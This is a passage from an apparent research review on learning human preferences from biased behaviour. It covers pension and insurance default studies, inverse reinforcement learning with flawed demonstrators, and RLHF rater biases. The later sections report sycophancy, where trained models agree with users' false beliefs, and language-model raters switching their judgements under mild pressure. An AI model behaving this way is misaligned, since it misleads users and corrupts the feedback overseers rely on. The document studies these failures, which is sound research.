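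The effort of opting out would explain this pattern, because someone who would like to save 1% of pay may put up with a 3% default but not a 6% one. For pensions, then, status quo bias looks more like inertia than fear of loss. But this inertia has limits. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues) found that when a firm set the default at 12% of income, a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate after a year.

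### Keeping an old health plan

People can catch up on postponed saving, but they can't recover what they overpaid for a year of insurance. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that made major changes to its employees' health insurance. Existing employees kept their plan unless they switched, while new employees had to choose one.

Handel's summary for LSE, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), describes the comparison that revealed the inertia. In a year when comprehensive insurance became more expensive, new employees were much less likely to choose it than employees who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it. The groups had about 1,500 people each and were almost identical demographically. If the same plans suited both groups, the difference must come from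 the earlier group already having a plan.

Handel needed more than the comparison to estimate what inertia cost employees, so he fitted a model of their health risks, risk aversion and inertia. He estimated an average cost of $2,032 a year, a figure that depends on the model being right about what each employee needed. The comparison also counts as inertia any good reasons existing employees may have had to stay that new ones lacked, such as knowing how their plan handled claims. It cannot distinguish employees who never noticed the new prices from those who noticed but were put off by the paperwork.

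An assistant that correctly identified each employee's inertia and corrected for it could still leave employees as a group worse off. When healthier people leave a comprehensive plan, those who remain cost more to insure, and premiums rise. In Handel's model, better individual choices made this adverse selection substantially worse.

### One household, several attitudes to risk

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts*, used insurance records to test whether one level of risk aversion could explain a household's choices of deductible (the part of each claim that the policyholder pays) for both its car and its home. They rejected this hypothesis, and many households appeared more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

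In *How general are risk preferences*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied employees' choices in five kinds of insurance, including health and disability, and how they invested their pensions. How much cover people took in one kind of insurance, relative to their colleagues, strongly predicted how much they took in others. But under a simple model, at most about 30% of employees seemed to make choices consistent with a single attitude to risk across all six decisions.

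Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether each household has the same level of risk aversion across different kinds of decisions, while Einav and colleagues looked for a stable ranking of households. If three households had risk aversion of 1, 2 and 3 for their cars, and 3, 4 and 5 for their homes, each household's level would change but their order would stay the same. A learner could therefore carry over how cautious someone is compared with other people, provided that it estimated the general level of caution separately for each kind of decision.

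Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' choices of deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with their choices of coverage limits in two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households by risk aversion was stable between decisions with similar stakes but not between decisions with very different ones. Differences in wealth or access to credit did not seem to explain this.

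The choices also do not show why people are cautious. Suppose a household pays $20 more a year to lower its deductible from $500 to $250, and has a 4% chance of a claim. The lower deductible saves it $10 a year on average. The household may believe that the chance is 8%, or know that it is 4% but treat it as 8%. Or it may mind paying after an accident twice as much as paying a premium. If the household is wrong about the chance, an assistant could correct the error by telling it the real figure. But the household may stand by its stronger dislike of paying after an accident. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, 2011) reports that deductible choices can reveal that people act on distorted probabilities, but cannot separate loss aversion from probability weighting without strong assumptions.

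*Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) assumes that each household has the same risk preferences across three lines of insurance, then uses a more flexible model of risky choice to work out what those preferences could be from the household's deductible choices. Choices that look like a change in preferences under the 2011 model can therefore help identify a single stable set of preferences under the more flexible one.

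Defaults can also distort inferences about attitudes to risk. An employee whose pension contains no shares may be cautious, or may have stayed in a fund the employer chose. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices*, used changes in default funds to separate the two explanations. They estimate that 94% of investors would prefer to hold some shares if nothing stood in the way, and that a cost of only $160 for changing a portfolio helps explain why their actual holdings differ so much from this.

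### Real stakes and unseen reasons

Default effects persist in employers' records, where pensions and health insurance are at stake and the groups are far larger than in the laboratory. This answers the objection that people might take more care when the sums are large. But the records are harder to interpret, because switching took real work for some people, while it took almost none in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question. Nobody measured how much work it took, what these people believed about the plan or whether they had read the letter.

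Field and laboratory results agree most closely on risk. Measured caution varies with the decision in field data and with the format of the question in the laboratory. The results agree less closely on loss aversion. The pension test is evidence against loss aversion as the reason people keep a default contribution rate, but it provides little evidence about how people would respond to a coin flip for $12.

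Larger samples also don't settle which standard to use for judging what is best. Choukhmane used the same estimated model to find the best default. If the policymaker is as patient as the employees and gives no extra weight to low earners, it is better to let people sign up themselves, because tax breaks and matching contributions already lead them to save too much for retirement. If the policymaker is more patient than the employees or gives more weight to low earners, the best policy is to enrol everyone by default at a contribution rate close to the most the employer will match.

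## Simulations: reward learning from demonstrators with known errors

In a simulation, researchers write down a reward function and program a demonstrator to pursue it with a chosen flaw. They show the learner only the demonstrator's behaviour, then compare the reward it infers with the one they wrote down. They can't make this comparison with pension records, because they don't know what the employees really wanted. Asking the employees would not settle it. *Human irrationality* points out that researchers would have to interpret the answers and would never find out if they were wrong about people's biases. Researchers also can't give a real person a bias the way an employer assigns a default.

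### Inferring tastes and temptation together

Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to infer preferences and errors together, using the diners who walk past donut shops. Their learner considers many possible diners, each with a liking for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, and a level of randomness in their choices. Each diner is also either time-consistent or one of two inconsistent types, naive or sophisticated. The inconsistent diners discount hyperbolically, and the learner infers how steeply. Every restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a donut can be tempting at the door but worth little afterwards.

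Suppose a diner heads for the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. The learner concludes that the diner either chooses very randomly or is naive. If the diner is naive, they must like the café more than donuts, because they set out for it, but only a little more, because they gave in. Another diner takes a long detour to the café. They may be avoiding the donut shop, or they may have wanted the noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The learner cannot tell from one walk which explanation is right, so it keeps both.

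Evans and colleagues drew these walks themselves, so there was no true reward function to check against, and they used human judges as the standard. For the diner who made three trips, 54% of 50 judges thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. With so few judges, the true split could easily be even. The evidence from single walks is better. Of several explanations, temptation was rated highest by 120 people who knew that the diner had gone to the café before. Still, human judges can be wrong about other people in the same way as a model, and the paper lists finding a better standard as a priority.

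### Learning the planner from thousands of grids

Evans and colleagues told their learner what form the bias might take, whereas Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work that out from behaviour. They generated random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with seven rewarding or punishing squares in each, and simulated six kinds of walker: optimal, overconfident, underconfident, and the myopic, naive and sophisticated walkers described earlier. The overconfident walker expects its moves to succeed more often than they do, so it walks close to danger. The underconfident one makes long detours around dangers it would probably never have hit. They also simulated a noisily rational version of each kind.

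The learner received 8,000 policies, each stating what the walker would do on every square of one grid. It assumed that the walker planned in the same way in all the grids, while the rewards differed from grid to grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It also does not rule out reversing the planner and all the rewards at once, so their two algorithms each add an assumption:

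1. **The rewards are known in some tasks.** The learner fits a planner to 7,000 grids with known rewards. It then keeps that planner fixed and searches for the rewards that explain the walker's behaviour in the other 1,000 grids.
2. **The walker is close to optimal.** The learner first trains a planner to imitate a simulated optimal walker. It uses this planner to make a first guess at the rewards in the real data, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

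In both algorithms the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning calculation. Gradient descent can adjust this network to fit biased behaviour, but its plans are only approximate.

Shah and colleagues scored each algorithm by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring the percentage of the attainable true reward that the plan collected. The table shows these percentages, averaged over ten runs. The first two columns of results come from the same kind of network, trained on simulated optimal or noisily rational walkers and then left unchanged. The results in the last column come from an exact planning calculation instead of the network.

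| Walker | Assumes optimality | Assumes noisy rationality | Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
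| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Noisy, no bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** | **71.9** |

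On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The second algorithm needed its near-optimal start. When Shah and colleagues removed that start and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the share fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

That failed version was the better predictor. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal walker's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the moves, although it recovered 98.1% of the reward. Prediction is hard because several moves are often equally good, but the ranking by predictive accuracy is still almost the reverse of the ranking by reward recovered, which is the one that matters. Christiano's warning about predictive accuracy applies here, since a developer who relied on that measure would have picked the worst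 algorithm.

For an optimal walker, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners, which are approximate, recovered about 87% to 88%. This loss of about 10 points is close to the gain from learning the planner instead of assuming noisy rationality, and the exact planner's advantage disappears when the walker is noisy. The table therefore supports a milder conclusion than Shah and colleagues' claim that the loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the bias.

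### Bias or noise?

Most of the poor results in the table come from noise. When the walkers made no random slips, a learner that assumed optimality did about as well with the biased ones (83% to 88%) as with the unbiased one (87%). With noise and no bias, the learner fell to 8.5%. Its low average of 67.0% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of systematic error.

Systematic error did more harm to the learner that assumed noisy rationality. It recovered 90.7% of the reward from noisy walkers without a bias, but only 77.3% and 74.5% from noisy walkers that were also present-biased. Algorithm 1, which had known rewards to learn from, recovered almost all of the reward from these walkers. Algorithm 2 recovered 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as the learner that assumed noisy rationality, so assuming that people are close to optimal did not correct present bias where it needed correcting.

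The scoring method probably understates the harm from bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can score well once it knows where the best square is, since it can go there and stay. A learner could still score well after badly overestimating how much the walker liked a small, tempting reward. The learner also saw what the walker would do from every square, including squares where the walker would meet no temptation on the way, while real people leave much sparser records.

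*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) later reran this benchmark with a network that maps a walker's policy directly to a reward function, without learning a planner first. The network had 5,000 grids with known rewards for training and 2,000 for checking, and it came close to the maximum score for every kind of walker. This suggests that approximate planning held back the earlier algorithms, though the new method still needs known rewards.

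The paper also tested systematic errors on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal and never went to the goal itself. Ordinary imitation methods ended up further from the goal than they had started. The new method covered 93% of the distance to the goal, compared with 96% for a robot trained on the true reward. The method worked better on consistently wrong behaviour than on very noisy behaviour, because a learner can undo a consistent error once it has learned how that error relates to known goals. But reaching 93% required 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations, the method covered only 50%. It also requires demonstrators to keep making the same errors after training.

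### Why a known bias can help

*Human irrationality* examines how much a learner could infer from biased behaviour if it knew the bias exactly. The paper changes one part of the planning calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of departure from rationality, including noise, optimism, myopia, hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion. In the first test, the learner had to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates after watching up to 30 steps of behaviour. For every kind except loss aversion, some strength of the bias made behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made it less informative.

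Random errors can reveal how much a person values a reward. Someone who always picks the better option will take a positive reward over nothing whether it is worth 1 or 3, so the choice doesn't show how much they value it. A noisily rational person takes the reward more reliably the more it is worth, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates its value to them.

Myopia can have the same effect. In the paper's driving example, a driver wants to merge between two slower cars in the next lane while keeping up speed. The learner considers four possible weights for speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead makes much the same manoeuvre whatever the weight, so the learner can only guess, with a probability of about 25% for the right weight. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. Seeing which happens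 raises the typical probability of the right weight to about 50%.

The paper also shows that when a myopic walker in a small grid goes to the nearer of two rewards, a learner that does not know about the myopia and assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Wrong assumptions like this did far more damage than the biases themselves. Learners that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs.

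This looks inconsistent with the table from Shah and colleagues, in which a learner making the same assumption still recovered 74% to 77% of the reward from present-biased walkers. The results differ partly because *Human irrationality* scores the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function, which penalizes confident errors heavily. That score is more relevant to a pooled prior, which carries both the learner's estimate and its confidence into the next task.

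The learner's model of the bias does not have to be exact. In many of the paper's tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a learner that confused two forms of myopia, a short horizon and steep discounting. The paper suggests training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task for a robot, since this could reveal more about what they want.

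### Options people never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A learner that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The inertia that Handel found in health insurance could mislead a learner in the same way, if it assumes that an employee rejected this year's plans when they never looked at them.

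Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four grids with patches of lava. The person picked the best route they had considered, and the learner interpreted that choice using a different set of routes. They measured how much reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the set the person had considered. In more than half the cases, the loss was zero or less. The average loss was about zero when both sets contained the best route. It was 0.23 when the learner's set included every route the person had considered plus a better one they had missed, as in the peanut example.

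It was much higher, at 2.06 on average and 24.7 at worst, when the person had missed the best route and had also considered routes that the learner left out. In one such case, the person compared two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner left out the worse route, and every alternative it included was shorter and crossed less lava than the chosen one, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long walks when the person disliked both.

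Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that learners should assume people considered many options rather than few. That would help in the lava example but not in the peanut example, where the learner already assumes the person considered more options than they did. The researchers also drew most of the option sets at random, whereas real shoppers tend to overlook the same dull packets, and an oversight that many shoppers share would look like a consistent preference in the data.

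### How fast the error grows

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the learner's model of people can, in principle, produce large errors in the inferred reward. When this happens, a better model offers little protection. Their proof covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the human, they construct a true human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward parameters $\theta^*$ differ from the learner's estimate $\tilde\theta$ by a squared error more than half the largest possible.

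The construction is contrived. The imagined human greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around each action in the data and otherwise behaves as the model assumes. Because these ranges are tiny, the model is almost right on average, but all the data comes from the ranges where it is wrong. A real bias is unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

Hong and colleagues then rule out such cases with two assumptions. One is that unlimited data would identify a single true reward function if the learner had the right model. The other, called strong log-concavity, limits how the probability of an action can vary with the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone switch to chocolate, raising it further must not make them switch back to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

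$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

$\pi^*$ is how the person really acts, $\tilde\pi$ is how the model predicts someone with the same rewards would act, and $c$ measures how strongly the second assumption holds. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is averaged over the situations the person gets into. If the model improves, the limit on the error falls in proportion.

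The second assumption can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid, where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is low or high, but not if it is in between.

Even when the assumptions hold, the limit allows serious mistakes. The student with a constant pull of two units towards evenings off satisfies both assumptions if rewards range from −1 to 1. The student writes on 27% of evenings, while the model predicts 73%, a divergence of 0.46. For that divergence, the formula allows a squared error of up to about 20, and the actual squared error of 4 is enough to reverse the student's preference.

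Hong and colleagues found no sign of the worst case in their experiments. In three grids, they simulated demonstrators who were myopic or overconfident. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, they simulated players who misjudged engine power and players who were still learning the game. In each case, the error in the inferred reward was small when the model of the demonstrator was nearly right, and it grew no faster than the divergence.

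In their last experiment, ten real people played the game, and a network learned to imitate them. The experimenters knew the reward because it was the position of the landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they often crashed before getting far enough across. When the learner assumed near-perfect play, it misjudged where the pad was. Its error shrank as the experimenters mixed more of the imitation network into its model of the players. This is encouraging, but it only shows that a learner does better when its model is closer to the correct one, not how to find the correct model when the pad's position is unknown.

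### Larger models and real people since 2025

More recent work uses harder tasks, though mostly without a known reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. Its method learns one reward function together with several planners that plan different distances ahead, and it estimates how far ahead people plan in each situation. It predicted 64.7% of people's actions in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

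These results concern prediction, which was a poor guide to the true reward in Shah and colleagues' grids. The new method's learned rewards were also consistent with the standard method's. Kim and colleagues seem to have improved the model of how people plan without much changing what it infers they want. The points awarded in both games can't serve as the true reward, because players may also have cared about other things, such as avoiding a frightening crash.

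*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) estimates which objects a driver pays attention to. The drivers were simulated, but the traffic scenes came from real driving recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset.

Two papers from 2026 study imperfect demonstrators mathematically. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with people who make mistakes at first and improve with practice. It gives guarantees for some methods and proves that guarantees are impossible in other cases. People who improve are an easier case than people with a lasting bias, because their behaviour becomes more reliable over time.

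*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines data from several flawed demonstrators. For each one, the learner needs an upper limit on how far they fall short of the best result. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. This works well if the demonstrators fall short in different ways, since each rules out different reward functions. If they all make the same mistake and have the same limit, those after the first rule out nothing more.

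### The missing experiment

None of these studies pooled rewards across tasks while the demonstrators shared an error. Shah and colleagues came close, since each of their walkers had the same bias in thousands of grids. But they placed the rewards at random in every grid, so there was no common reward for the bias to distort. The shared bias helped their learner because it was the only thing that stayed the same across grids. The other simulations either inferred rewards one task at a time or, like *Supervised Reward Inference*, gave the learner the true rewards during training.

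Research on pooled rewards has the opposite gap. *Supervised Reward Inference* notes that these methods speed up learning but don't directly handle flawed demonstrations. Tran and colleagues, for example, simulated users who had no systematic errors.

The Lunar Lander players are the closest case with real people. They shared an error, and the experimenters knew where the landing pads really were, but the learner inferred each pad's position separately. A prior learned from hundreds of such landings would probably have placed the pads closer to the middle than they really were. Kim and colleagues did fit one reward function to many people at once, but nobody knows how much of that function reflects an error those people share.

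A direct test could combine walkers like those of Shah and colleagues with a learner such as Xu and colleagues' MandRIL, both available since 2019. Every grid would contain small treats and larger, more distant rewards, with the true values of both staying roughly the same across grids. Every walker would be naive about temptation. The learner would train on 10, 100 or 1,000 of these grids, then infer the rewards in a new grid from a few demonstrations by an unbiased walker. If the Gaussian illustration is right, the learner should overvalue the treats by about as much after 1,000 grids as after 100, but with more confidence. If different walkers had biases in opposite directions, the error should shrink instead.

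## Raters and language models: what preference data passes on

Developers of language models already pool preference data across tasks, on a much larger scale than a few thousand grids. They usually train a single reward model to score answers to every kind of request, from recipes to legal questions. For instance, Wu (2026) trained the reward models in *Aligning to Illusions* on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. A new request seldom matches an old one exactly, so the reward model has to score answers by features that predicted raters' choices on other requests.

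Suppose raters judge answers by their quality $q$, but also have a constant pull $b$ towards some feature $f$, such as length:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(f_A - f_B)$$

A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly gives each answer the score $q + bf$. If the pull affects raters only when they judge recipes, the model can confine the bonus $bf$ to recipes. If it affects them on every kind of request, the model will probably learn a general bonus and apply it even to requests unlike any that raters saw.

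Hiring more raters would not remove a bias that they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could create such a bias by shifting most raters' judgements in the same direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet. There is more evidence about other biases that raters may share, and about how firmly raters hold their preferences.

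### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of AI answers. They picked the better answer in each pair, and for ten of the pairs they then explained their choice on a page that showed only one answer. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

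Ghafouri and colleagues had called this kind of blindness a warning sign that ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. But people's explanations make the 91% result less stark. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation drew on the answer Wu had substituted. In 34.5%, it still drew on the answer the person had chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. Some people may have remembered their reasons without noticing the swap, or noticed it and not bothered to object.

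The swap shows that many raters have a weak grasp of what they chose and why, but it can't show that the choice was a mistake, because it came after the choice. Wu's participants also agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. That much disagreement suggests a lot of random variation, since a strong shared error would have made raters agree more.

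Developers could replace human raters with language models, and Wu tested fifteen of them, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all older than today's leading models. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. When the experimenter calmly told it that it had made the opposite choice, nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Some seem to have caught the mix-up only because their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When the models had given only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the rates of three other models also rose significantly. Six models detected nearly every mix-up with or without explanations.

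Mild pressure worked much better than misattribution at changing models' choices. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Using models instead of human raters could therefore swap one tendency to agree for another. The figure doesn't mean that 91% of a model's labels are unreliable, because nobody challenges the model's choices in ordinary labelling.

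### Why random label errors are the wrong test

Wu also examined what wrong labels do to a reward model, by flipping a random share of the labels in the training data. If $p$ is the chance that a label favours the better answer, flipping a share $s$ of labels changes it to

$$p' = s + (1 - 2s)\,p$$

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an answer that raters preferred 80% of the time still wins 62% of the time. The better answer still wins more often as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Random flips therefore shrink the differences that a reward model learns, but they do not favour any kind of answer.

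The experiment supports this. For a small network, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For a network with 23 times as many parameters, it halved at about 33%. With 30% of labels wrong, the small network's accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by only 4.5 percentage points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would miss most of the damage. The damage mattered in use, where picking the best of up to 64 answers with a reward model trained on data with half the labels flipped was no better than picking at random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising.

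A shared error can reverse a preference that random errors would only weaken. Suppose raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 60% of the time. Flipping 30% of labels at random lowers this to 54%. If raters instead share a bias of 0.8 units towards the inaccurate answer because it agrees with the user, the figure drops to 40%, and the reward model learns to score the inaccurate answer higher. As with MandRIL, a test on fresh data from the same people would not expose the error.

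Wu also tried concentrating the flips on close calls, where people are most likely to waver. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences reversed the small network's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% for the same number of random flips. But the close-call flips didn't favour longer, friendlier or more familiar answers, so they don't test a shared error either.

In the reward model trained on the original labels, longer answers scored slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.16 between score and length). The correlation rose to 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped, 0.29 with 30%, and 0.39 with 50%, at which point the labels contained no information about preferences. Random labeling errors can therefore give a reward model a systematic bias, apparently because it relies more on surface features as the preference signal weakens. So a reward model's bias toward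 longer answers doesn't prove that its raters had the same bias.

### Agreement with the user

The best-studied systematic error among raters is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Models that learn this preference go along with what a user believes even when it is false, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing comparison data. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

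Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider two reasons why raters might do this. A rater may like the answer that seems kinder to the user without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and reward the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the error should be worst when the person who writes the request also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

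This error persists when ratings are pooled, whereas political slant might cancel out because raters who favour one side of a dispute can offset those who favour the other. Suppose one user writes that climate change is a hoax, another writes that it will kill everyone by 2030, and raters lean towards the agreeable answer in both cases. The two answers have opposite content, so any preference for content averages out, while raters reward agreement both times. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model can therefore learn that agreement is good even from data that cover both sides of an issue.

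Training then enlarges the effect. In the standard set-up, the ideal outcome of training a language model against a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\kappa\, r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage and $\kappa$ measures how hard the developer optimises. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$.) Their first theorem is that the frequency of any behaviour rises exactly when, among the base model's own answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{\kappa r}$.

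In an invented example, raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.4. The base model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers. If the reward model gives every agreeing answer 0.4 more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.4\kappa}$. The trained model then agrees 39% of the time with $\kappa = 1$, 76% with $\kappa = 5$, and about 96% with $\kappa = 10$, even though raters preferred the agreeing answer only 60% of the time. The effect is much weaker if the base model rarely agrees with false claims. Starting from 1%, $\kappa = 5$ raises the rate only to 7%.

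Whether training makes a model agree more depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones, and a majority for agreement among raters is not enough. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and that in the tenth they choose the correcting one 99% of the time, perhaps because the false claim is dangerous. The average is then $0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.28$, so on average the reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimisation this average determines whether the model drifts towards agreement or correction, provided the reward model can represent the raters' choices exactly. With stronger optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the drift.

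Researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

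These reward models favoured correction on most questions, a milder finding than the paper's title suggests. Still, a model was more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it. The link from raters to reward is also less certain than the link from reward to behaviour. Shapira and colleagues measured a tilt in reward models, but a reward model might score a wrong answer highly because it can't identify the right one, whatever its raters preferred. The case that raters are responsible rests on the theorem and the earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues.

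### Familiar wording and length

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it with findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and find fluent text more truthful. Their model of the reward that raters' judgements imply has the same form as the constant pull above, with typicality $t$ as the feature:

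$$r = q + \alpha\, t + \text{noise}, \qquad t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is again the answer's quality, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the answer. A positive $\alpha$ means raters favor the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

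If 0.57 works like a reward in the noisy-rationality formula, an answer that is more predictable by 0.4 natural-log units per word fragment would beat an equally good answer about 56% of the time. That gap is about the average between paired short stories in another experiment, described below. The effect on any one comparison is small, but it could recur on almost every request.

The same reasoning as for sycophancy then gives the trained model's behaviour:

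$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\kappa q}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \alpha\kappa$$

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. If a pretrained model tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, the first joke's share becomes 69% with $\gamma = 2$ and 88% with $\gamma = 5$. This would help explain why a model asked to name a US state keeps naming California and Texas. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula, though, because it is based on the average log-probability per word fragment, while $\gamma$ applies to the probability of the whole answer.

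Raters' preference for the familiar answer may not be an error. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and the clearer one may well be more predictable, so some of $\alpha$ may reflect a quality that raters want and would defend. Nobody asked the HelpSteer raters whether they stood by this preference. The narrowing of a model's output looks more like a harm than the ratings do, since a user who asks for ten jokes probably wants ten different ones.

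Researchers also disagree about whether preference data causes the narrowing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of their training. At every stage, the models wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts, and the study used an untuned model from the other family to measure how surprising the stories were. After the models learned to imitate example answers, their stories were 9.2% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24.9% less for Zephyr. After training on preferences, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%. By this measure, all of the narrowing happened before the models were trained on preferences.

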